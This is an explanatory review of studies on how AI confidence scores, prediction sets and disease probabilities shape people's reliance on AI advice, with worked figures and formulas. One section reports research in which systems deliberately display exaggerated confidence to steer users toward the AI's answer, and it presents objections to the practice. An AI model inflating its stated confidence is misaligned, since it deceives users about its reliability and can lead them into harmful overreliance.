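### Labels that match the answer and labels that mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the confidence label is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice came from a script that was right on ten of the puzzles.

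On eight puzzles, the confidence label fit the advice, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, it showed low confidence in a right answer or high confidence in a wrong one, and on the other five it showed medium confidence. Accuracy rose between the first and final answers by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones.

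Appropriate reliance was 0.47 on the matched puzzles and 0.25 on the mismatched ones. Fregosi and colleagues count a response as appropriate if the person ends up correct despite wrong advice, or follows correct advice after first answering wrong. When the person's first answer already matched the advice, the response counts as appropriate if they became more confident in a correct answer or less confident in a wrong one.

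Misleading labels were especially harmful when the advice was right. The researchers calculated the ratio of the odds that a person kept a wrong answer despite right advice to the odds that they corrected it. A ratio above 1 means that keeping the wrong answer was more common. The ratio was 0.54 on the matched puzzles and 6.29 on the mismatched ones, where all the right advice carried a low-confidence label.

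Fregosi and colleagues describe the matched labels as calibrated, but calibration is a property of a set of answers. Even a calibrated system gives some wrong answers with high confidence, and the study would count those as miscalibrated. To produce only matched labels, a system would have to identify all its wrong answers, and then there would be no reason to recommend them. The study therefore compares informative labels with misleading ones on single answers, not a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Every participant saw the same mixture, in which the high and low labels matched the advice on 8 of 15 puzzles, close to chance.

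So the 18-point difference is better evidence that people act on the label, and can't be used to estimate what a developer would gain by calibrating a product. Participants also rated advice as more useful when it had a high-confidence label than when it had a low-confidence one (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label matched the answer made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

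Misleading labels might do more harm to more capable users. In a pilot, people working alone got only about 26% of the puzzles right, so wrong advice usually replaced an answer that was already wrong. Someone who normally gets 70% right would more often give up a correct answer by following wrong advice shown with high confidence.

Everyone in the study also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the matched puzzles may have been easier to correct, a problem Fregosi and colleagues partly acknowledge. No group saw the advice without labels, so the study can't show whether the labels helped overall.

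### Learning what a score means

A misleading confidence score is less of a problem if it is off in a consistent way and people can learn to correct for it. Someone who discovers that an AI is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence can read later 90% scores as 70%. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people learn to do this in a session of about nine minutes.

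Li and Steyvers gave each of 200 participants 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI judged most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They had to decide whether the AI was right, and found out immediately afterwards. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but each person was randomly assigned to one of four mappings from confidence to correctness.

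| Mapping | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence almost completely, and by the end they did as well as the standard group. The reversed mapping, where higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers define failure as accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 trials.

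Li and Steyvers's task was easier than reading a real model's confidence. The distributions they used imply an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the four models in the satellite study. Even their standard mapping was not strictly calibrated, since an answer shown at 60% was right about 96% of the time. One confident error doesn't show that a real model's confidence is inflated, so a user needs to see many more answers to tell.

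### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which each person starts with a belief about what the AI's confidence means and adjusts it after every answer. The belief has two parts. The intercept $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and the slope $w$ is how much the person's estimate changes with the AI's confidence. If the AI states confidence $c$, the person's estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right satisfies

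$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The logarithms convert probabilities to log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. With $b = 0$ and $w = 1$, the person accepts the AI's figure as stated. A negative $b$ lowers every figure, which is needed when the AI is overconfident. A $w$ of zero means the person ignores the figure, and a negative $w$ means they treat high confidence as evidence against the answer.

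Next, the person sees whether the AI was right. Let $g$ be 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The person's surprise is $\delta = g - v$, and both parts of the belief shift in proportion to it:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the shift. Because of the extra factor in the update to $w$, the person learns nothing about the slope from an answer given with 50% confidence but a lot from one given with 90%.

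The fitted averages at the start were $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$. At 50% confidence, these values give an estimate of 65%, so the average participant began by trusting the AI somewhat too much at that level. The average participant also expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. For example, such a person might see an answer at 90% confidence, where the log-odds are 2.20, with an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both $b$ and $w$.

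Before the outcome, the log-odds of the person's estimate are $0.60 + 0.69 \times 2.20 = 2.12$, so they think the answer is about 89% likely to be right. The answer is wrong, so the surprise is $-0.89$. The intercept falls by $0.18 \times 0.89 = 0.16$ to 0.44. The slope falls by $0.18 \times 0.89 \times 2.20 = 0.35$ to 0.34. The next time the AI states 90%, the log-odds are $0.44 + 0.34 \times 2.20 = 1.18$, so the person's estimate is about 77%.

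A right answer at 90% would have raised the estimate only from 89% to 90%, because the person already expected it to be right. After the error, it takes six right answers in a row at 90% confidence to bring the estimate back above its starting level. The error can also make the person more willing to accept an answer that the AI marks as doubtful. Their estimate for an answer at 10% confidence rises from 29% to 43%, because a flatter slope makes all the figures less informative.

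In the fitted model, learning rates differed between parts of the belief and between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, for example, general trust (the intercept) changed faster after errors (0.46) than after right answers (0.29), and ended at −1.9. Individuals differed most in the reversed group. After an error by the AI, people who learned the mapping adjusted their slope at a rate of 0.50, compared with 0.015 for those who didn't. The learners ended with a slope of −2.15, meaning they trusted the AI less when it showed higher confidence, while the others ended at about zero, meaning they had mostly stopped using the confidence figure.

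The model predicts 75% of individual decisions and closely reproduces the group averages. The evidence for it comes only from a game in which people judged the AI and had no answer of their own. Someone who has already formed a view about a puzzle or a diagnosis may learn differently.

### What happens without feedback

Participants in this experiment could learn because they found out immediately whether each answer was right, which is unusual outside a laboratory. A patient who takes a slightly wrong dose, for example, may never know.

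In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify the US city in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI's help. The AI was 70% accurate in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

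Over the next 30 photographs, people adopted advice from the overconfident AI 70% of the time, from the calibrated one 57% of the time and from the underconfident one 40% of the time, although all three were equally accurate. Advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. An average error of ten points in the displayed confidence removed about 40% of the benefit.

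In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave feedback during the ten practice photographs. About three quarters now recognised the problem. But people with the overconfident AI became too cautious. Their adoption rate fell from 70% to 46%, below the 59% for the calibrated AI, and their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly different from before. They also rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy, though the predictions had not changed.

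The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. People also practiced on only ten photographs, compared with the 50 trials Li and Steyvers used. A better test would tell people how far to adjust, for instance by saying that answers marked 80% are right about 70% of the time.

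Recent work suggests that people's reliance on chatbots also depends on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some people got an assistant that was always right in earlier conversations, and others got one that was always wrong. With feedback, people accepted the first assistant's answer 67% of the time and the second's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not rely less on the assistant that had always been wrong.

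These assistants argued for their answers in conversation and displayed no confidence scores, so the result is about whether people can learn how accurate an adviser is. People would need to know that before they could correct an adviser's scores. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first experiment. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, but there is little reason to expect a newer one to argue for wrong answers less persuasively.

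### Slow recovery after confident errors

Even with feedback, a short run of confident errors can affect how people use a system long after it has returned to normal. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, staked up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

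One group saw 60 answers with reasonably informative confidence figures. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. The average bet was 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second, and 89% of judgements were right in the first group, compared with 78% in the second. Five right answers with very low confidence lowered bets less but reduced winnings almost as much.

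Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Winnings from question 19 onwards | Right judgements up to question 40 | Right judgements after question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 207¢ | 92% | 92% | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 188¢ | 87% | 88% | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 193¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 158¢ | 86% | 90% | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 147¢ | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ |
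| 9 | 118¢ | 72% | 84% | 5.8¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five errors, people eventually regained most of their ability to use the confidence figures and judged the AI's answers nearly as well as the undisturbed group (90% against 92%), but they still bet 1.5 cents less.

Some of this caution is reasonable, since a participant can't know that the errors are over, but it becomes harmful when it lasts for dozens of normal answers. When confident errors appeared only in the maths answers or only in the trivia answers, people lowered their bets on both kinds of question, though more on the affected kind. A user who gets a confidently wrong train time from a chatbot may also lose some trust in its medical answers, which might be much better or much worse.

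### The case for exaggerated confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system may help people more by showing higher confidence than it has, whereas the studies described so far treat accurate confidence as the goal. They reason that people tend to underuse good advice. In four tasks with two possible answers, participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could then move their mark. They moved it only about half the time, even though the researchers had told them that the advice was about 80% accurate.

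Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train a model of human behaviour, which predicts whether a person will move their mark and, if so, how far. They then searched for the distortion of the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. If $x$ is the log-odds of the original advice, the displayed probability is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{sign}(x)\,(\alpha|x| + \beta)}}.$$

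With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the display shows the AI's confidence unaltered. A larger $\alpha$ exaggerates confidence more steeply, and $\beta$ sets a minimum. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, the recommended answer never appears with less than 73% confidence. Neither parameter changes the recommendation. The fitted distortion had a large $\beta$, so even advice that barely favoured one answer appeared with considerable confidence.

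The researchers tested this on new participants, 50 for each task. Participants' accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved more with the exaggerated scores than with the honest ones. The same distortion also raised final accuracy in the UK, by 8.5 percentage points over honest scores for dating paintings and by 1.7 points for recognising cities.

The accuracy of the advice explains much of the benefit. In a two-choice task, persuading people to switch in a random fraction $s$ of their disagreements with the AI changes accuracy by

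$$s\,(A - H).$$

For the paintings, the advice was 90% accurate and people alone were 64% accurate, so switching to the AI's answer in an extra tenth of disagreements raises accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. For guessing incomes, where the figures were 78% and 70%, the gain is 0.8 points. If the person is more accurate than the AI, switching more often lowers accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that the advice was generally more accurate than the participants and that they didn't test experts.

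A further experiment on the paintings suggests that the exaggerated scores did little to help people tell good advice from bad. One group saw the same high confidence on every answer, so the scores gave no clue to which answers were doubtful. After adjusting for people's initial answers, this group's accuracy rose by 29.1 points, compared with 28.5 for the fitted distortion and 19.0 for the honest scores. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, but the results suggest that the benefit came mainly from getting people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. This also increases overreliance when the advice is wrong.

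A more principled argument for distortion is that people may misread honest probabilities. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, start from prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the values they used, people give a stated 80% about the weight that 68% should have. To make people treat a true 80% as 80%, their correction displays it as about 94%.

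Nizri and colleagues tested adjustments to a model's probabilities with 150 people deciding whether to cancel outdoor activities because of rain, and 175 deciding whether to approve loans. Calibrating the probabilities barely changed the correlation between people's decisions and the model's predictions, while calibrating and then distorting them raised it significantly. People's stated trust was about the same either way. But a stronger correlation only shows that people responded more to the predictions. Nizri and colleagues don't report whether the decisions turned out better, and more extreme numbers could produce more extreme responses without improving decisions.

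One objection to showing exaggerated confidence scores is that it is dishonest, because a user will take "94%" at face value. Someone weighing the risk of a wrong dose against the effort of checking it would then check too rarely. The developer distorts the score to serve a goal such as average accuracy, which the user may not share. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead people and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a developer could use the same technique to steer people into decisions that harm them. Fregosi and colleagues say exaggeration may be a useful nudge in simple settings, but warn that it could increase both overreliance and underreliance where the stakes are high.

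Distorting scores to offset how people misread probabilities might still be defensible if it reliably communicated the true risk. That would require evidence that people who see 94% come away believing 80%. People probably differ too much for one correction to work for all of them, but Nizri and colleagues used a single average value for US respondents.

The other objection to exaggerating an AI's confidence is that users learn. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers and assumed that people's response to advice would stay the same. In the dots experiment, people with feedback learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. To keep the effect, a developer would then have to exaggerate further, which would produce more of the confident errors that reduced bets in the game by Dhuliawala and colleagues. The effect would last longest where users rarely find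 out whether an answer was right, which is also where they would be least likely to notice that the exaggeration had misled them.

Telling users that the scores are exaggerated would answer the objection that exaggeration is dishonest, but it might also remove the benefit. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident, they took less of its advice than people did from an equally accurate AI whose scores matched its accuracy.

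## Showing a set of possible answers

A prediction set replaces a single answer and its confidence score with a list of possible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The list is short when the AI's confidence is fairly high and longer when it isn't. A low score on a single answer marks it as doubtful but offers no alternative. For example, a doctor who sees "eczema, 38%" beside a photograph of a rash knows that the diagnosis is uncertain, but not whether the other candidates are harmless or dangerous.

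Developers usually build these lists with a statistical method called conformal prediction. It works with any classifier (a system that chooses among a fixed set of labels), even one whose probabilities aren't calibrated.

### From held-out examples to a list

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure. The developer sets aside some examples with known labels and scores how badly the true label of each one fits. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a true label with a probability of 98% scores 0.02 and one with 7% scores 0.93. With $n$ held-out examples and an acceptable miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $k$-th smallest score, where

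$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the software scores every possible label in the same way and lists those at or below the cutoff.

Suppose a developer has 19 held-out photographs of rashes and wants 90% of lists to contain the true label (90% coverage). Then $k = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$. The scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.93. The 18th smallest is 0.80, so the list includes every label with a probability of at least 20%.

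| | Easy photograph | Hard photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eczema | 94% | 38% |
| Psoriasis | 3% | 30% |
| Ringworm | 2% | 22% |
| Melanoma | 1% | 10% |
| List shown | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 19 others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. The score is at or below the cutoff in 18 of those 20 places, which gives 90% coverage. This holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier gives many true labels high scores, which raises the cutoff and makes the lists longer.

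### What the 90% means

The 90% is an average over cases. If lists contain the right label for 95% of the easy photographs and 70% of the hard ones, and four fifths of the photographs are easy, overall coverage is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the figure as a measure of uncertainty for each patient. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data. A developer can guarantee coverage for chosen groups by calculating a separate cutoff for each, but this requires enough held-out examples from every group.

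The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. With only 19 examples, about one sample in twelve would give a cutoff with long-run coverage below 80%. With 1,000, coverage would usually be within two percentage points of the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee formally holds for a sample of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small. The guarantee also stops holding if new cases differ from the held-out ones, for example because patients start sending phone pictures to software tested on clinic photographs.

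Even a list with the right coverage can leave out the most important label. The hard photograph has a 10% chance of melanoma, which might justify a referral, but melanoma isn't on the list because the method treats all missing labels as equally bad. A plain list also doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that calibrated probabilities are more useful in principle, since a doctor with no further information could weigh them against how harmful each mistake would be. But calibrating probabilities across many labels takes far more data than finding one cutoff.

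### Do people answer better with a list?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether varying the length of the list itself helps. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and gave them either no help, the AI's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. They matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, and neither showed probabilities or the AI's ranking. Participants could choose any label, on the list or off it, and learned the right answer after each response.

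The effect sizes in the table are differences in average accuracy, divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | AI's top answer right | Average length of conformal set | Effect against no help | Effect against three labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

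On the emotions task, people got 59.1% right with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. A less efficient way of building the sets raised their average length from 2.5 to 2.8 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

This is good evidence that a list of varying length is better than one of fixed length, but not that a list is better than a single answer, because no group saw the AI's top answer alone. On emotions and names, people with conformal sets were less accurate than the AI's top answer, so they would have done better to always follow it.

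### Lists against probabilities, on ordinary and corrupted images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help. The others saw the AI's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set meant to contain the correct label 95% of the time. The set listed the most likely labels first, without probabilities. Four of the 16 images were ordinary, and the other 12 were heavily corrupted with blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the held-out images used to calibrate the sets.

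| Images | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets (8 labels on average) | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Corrupted, easy | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets (30 labels) | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets (91 labels) | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| All images | 63% | 64% | 66% |

People without help got 41% right overall, and all three displays improved on that by similar amounts. On hard ordinary images, long sets cancelled the advantage, with accuracy of only 53% when sets averaged about 52 labels. When people with conformal sets answered wrongly, the right label was on their list 60% of the time.

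The sets did best on hard corrupted images, but a user couldn't have known which images were hard. The researchers called an image hard if the AI gave its true label a probability below about 49%, so the AI's single answer was usually wrong on these images. Hard images made up half the test. In a product where most images are easy, a single answer with its probability might do as well or better.

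The coverage guarantee did not apply to the corrupted images either. The sets still contained the right label for 18 of the 20 hard ones, compared with 8 of 20 for the ten-answer lists, because the sets had grown so long. On another kind of unfamiliar image, the AI might be confident but wrong and produce short sets that omit the right label. On the images with the longest sets, people who had 91 labels to read did no better than people without help, who got 52% right.

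### Requiring people to choose from the list

People can lose the benefit of a good list by rejecting it at the wrong times. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, therefore proposed that the software should accept only answers from the list, and tested the idea in simulations. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then tested it with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about noisy images in 16 categories. The strict version required people to choose from the list, while the lenient one also let them click "Other" and pick any label.

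The strict version gave higher accuracy across the whole range of competitive coverage settings. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $c$ be the share of lists that contain the right label. Let $r$ be how often people leave an incomplete list and find the right answer, and $\ell$ how often they leave a complete list from which they would have chosen correctly. If the option to leave changes nothing else, it improves accuracy only when

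$$(1-c)\,r > c\,\ell.$$

At 95% coverage, $r$ must be more than 19 times $\ell$. If people wrongly abandon 2% of complete lists in this way, they must rescue 38% of the incomplete ones to break even.

The participants were not specialists, and the AI was more accurate (84.8%) than people working alone (76.0%). Someone who usually outperforms the AI would have more to lose from having their choices restricted. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that they used a single set of images and call for studies with experts such as doctors.

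### When the right answer is missing

The objection to the strict version is that it can force a mistake on someone who would have been right alone. A dermatologist who recognises the melanoma in the hard photograph could not enter it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and give a way to limit how often it happens. They assume that shortening a list never makes a person miss a right answer that is still on it. The rate of harm is then

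$$H = \Pr(\text{person right alone and right label missing from the list}).$$

With 90% coverage and people who are right 76% of the time, this would be 7.6% of cases if the AI's misses were unrelated to people's mistakes. It would be lower if both tended to fail on the same images. A developer can estimate $H$ before anyone uses the system, from answers that people gave without help. If a candidate cutoff would have harmed $m$ of $n$ held-out answers, the method accepts it when

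$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the highest acceptable rate of harm. With 119 held-out answers, a 5% limit allows five harmed answers and a 1% limit allows none.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on recorded answers, including those from the 2,751 participants. Every system that shortened the lists caused some harm, and a 1% limit on harm ruled out the most accurate systems. A hospital would have to decide how many extra right answers justify one error caused by a shortened list. The limit also depends on an assumption that no experiment can verify, because nobody can answer the same question afresh both with and without the list. A weaker assumption, which experiments can check on average, gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

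Another option is to show a list only when it is likely to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies how to learn when to show information and when to withhold it, using the same image data. De Toni, Okati and colleagues change the lists instead in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024). They prove that conformal sets are generally not the lists that would make people most accurate, and their alternative did better in simulations. However, lists that raise average accuracy may still harm some individuals.

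### Unequal benefits

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that using a separate cutoff for each group to even out coverage made the benefits of the sets less equal. They tested 600 people on three tasks, one of which was identifying the occupations of people in photographs. On that task, sets with a single cutoff raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and 8% for older people. With separate cutoffs, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The figures for older people are too uncertain to establish harm, but the gap also widened on the other two tasks, including one with recordings of emotional speech, where a single cutoff had helped about equally with male and female voices.

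This is probably because the AI needs longer lists to reach the same coverage for a harder group, and longer lists help people less. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) shows the trade-off using two simulated users: one who always recognises the right label if it is on the list, so only coverage matters, and one who picks from the list at random, so length matters too. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising list length rather than coverage across groups. That may suit people who are free to ignore the list, as their participants were. If people must choose from the list, it could concentrate forced errors in the harder group, whose lists would omit the right answer more often.

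### Lists from language models

Researchers have also begun to build prediction sets from language models. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) did so for ten types of decision in scientific work, with a target of 95% coverage. A version that used the state of the task as well as the question produced smaller sets for all ten types, at similar overall coverage. These results don't show whether scientists make better decisions with the sets. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a persistent gap between progress in conformal methods and their practical impact. It suggests the gap exists because people usually care about the consequences of a decision, and a prediction set is only a step towards making one.

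Open questions to a chatbot have no fixed set of labels to score. A developer could instead have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and show the groups that pass a cutoff, but the set will still miss the right answer if the model never produces it.

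## Disease probabilities shown to radiologists

An AI that reads X-rays can give a doctor the probability that a patient has a disease, instead of a diagnosis with a confidence score. When there are only two possible answers, the probability is easy to convert into a confidence score. A 5% probability of pneumonia amounts to 95% confidence that the patient doesn't have it, and a probability near 50% favors neither answer. The probability describes the patient rather than the AI's chance of being right. The doctor usually has other evidence about the patient, and has to work out how far the AI's probability should change their own estimate.

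In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well radiologists use an AI's disease probabilities. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Some readings came with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), some with both and some with neither. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability of disease and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

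Most of the radiologists saw different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between repeat assessments, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray. Before starting, the radiologists saw how it had performed in earlier research and looked at 50 examples of its output.

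Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared every reading with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They counted a disease as present if that average was above 50%. Their main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

### A more accurate AI that didn't help on average

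The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have raised the AUROC to 0.88.

Without the AI, the radiologists' estimates differed from its predictions by 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the predictions cut that gap by 4 points but brought the estimates no closer to the specialists' verdict. The average error was about 23 points without the AI and changed by 0.3 points with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing patients' clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points.

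The average effect combines benefits and harms. When the AI put the probability of disease below 20%, seeing its prediction improved the radiologists' estimates. When the prediction was in the middle of the scale, both their estimates and their treatment decisions got worse. There were too few predictions above 80% to say much about their effect. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, but those who had been confident that the disease was absent did worse with it.

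The AI's lead over the radiologists is less certain than the 78% figure suggests. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' verdict with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. The harm from uncertain predictions still appeared under most of the alternative standards they tried.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors by radiologists, who give the AI's evidence too little weight and treat it as independent of their own. To illustrate the second error, suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist's reading alone implies a 30% probability for one patient, and the AI's prediction alone implies 50%.

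The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The odds start at 1/9. The radiologist's reading raises them to 3/7, which multiplies them by 27/7, or about 3.9. The AI's prediction raises them from 1/9 to 1, which multiplies them by 9. If the two readings are independent, meaning that among patients with the disease (and among those without it) one reading gives no clue to the other, both factors apply:

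$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{27}{7} \times 9 = \frac{27}{7} \approx 3.9,$$

which is a probability of about 79%.

If the radiologist and the AI both based their readings on the same shadow on the X-ray, and the AI had already used everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist's reading adds nothing and the right answer is 50%. Someone who arrives at 79% has counted the shadow twice. The correct figure depends on how much the two readings overlap, which a percentage on a screen doesn't show.

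To estimate both errors together, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists arrive at a final probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log(\text{AI's factor}) + d\,\log(\text{radiologist's own odds}).$$

The AI's factor is the number by which its prediction multiplies the odds. An ideal radiologist would have $b = d = 1$ and use a factor that allows for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists ignored this overlap, gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight ($b = 0.26$), and gave their own evidence nearly full weight ($d = 0.88$).

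The table applies those weights to the patient above and to a second patient. The radiologist is fairly worried about the second patient, but the AI gives a much lower probability of disease than the radiologist does.

| | First patient | Second patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone | 30% | 60% |
| AI alone | 50% | 30% |
| Combined, if the evidence is independent | 79% | 85% |
| Combined, if the AI used everything the radiologist saw | 50% | 30% |
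| Radiologist with the fitted weights | 46% | 67% |

If the overlap is complete, the two errors nearly cancel for the first patient but not for the second. The AI's 30% for the second patient is three times the usual rate of disease, so taken alone it counts as evidence that the patient is ill, and the radiologist's estimate rises from 60% to 67%. If the AI's 30% already reflects whatever worried the radiologist, the radiologist's estimate should fall to 30%.

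Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person whose only error is to underweight the AI's prediction never does worse with it than without it, because they adjust their estimate in the right direction, just not far enough. An uncertain prediction can do harm when a person ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own, because they may then adjust in the wrong direction. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although the best use of both sources would have lowered them.

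In 23% of assessments, ignoring the overlap reversed the direction in which the AI's evidence should have shifted the radiologists' estimates, and seeing the prediction increased their error by 4.2 points. In another 25%, the direction was right and the shift was no larger than it should have been, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52%, the direction was right but the shift was too large before any underweighting, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Averaged across all assessments, seeing the prediction barely changed the error.

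The model correctly predicts the direction of the effects but not their size. It predicts an improvement of only 1.8 points for the group that improved by 9.5. Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand how the AI works. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed their data and also found that radiologists underweight the AI. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, which counts against the idea that fear of liability made them reluctant to rule out disease.

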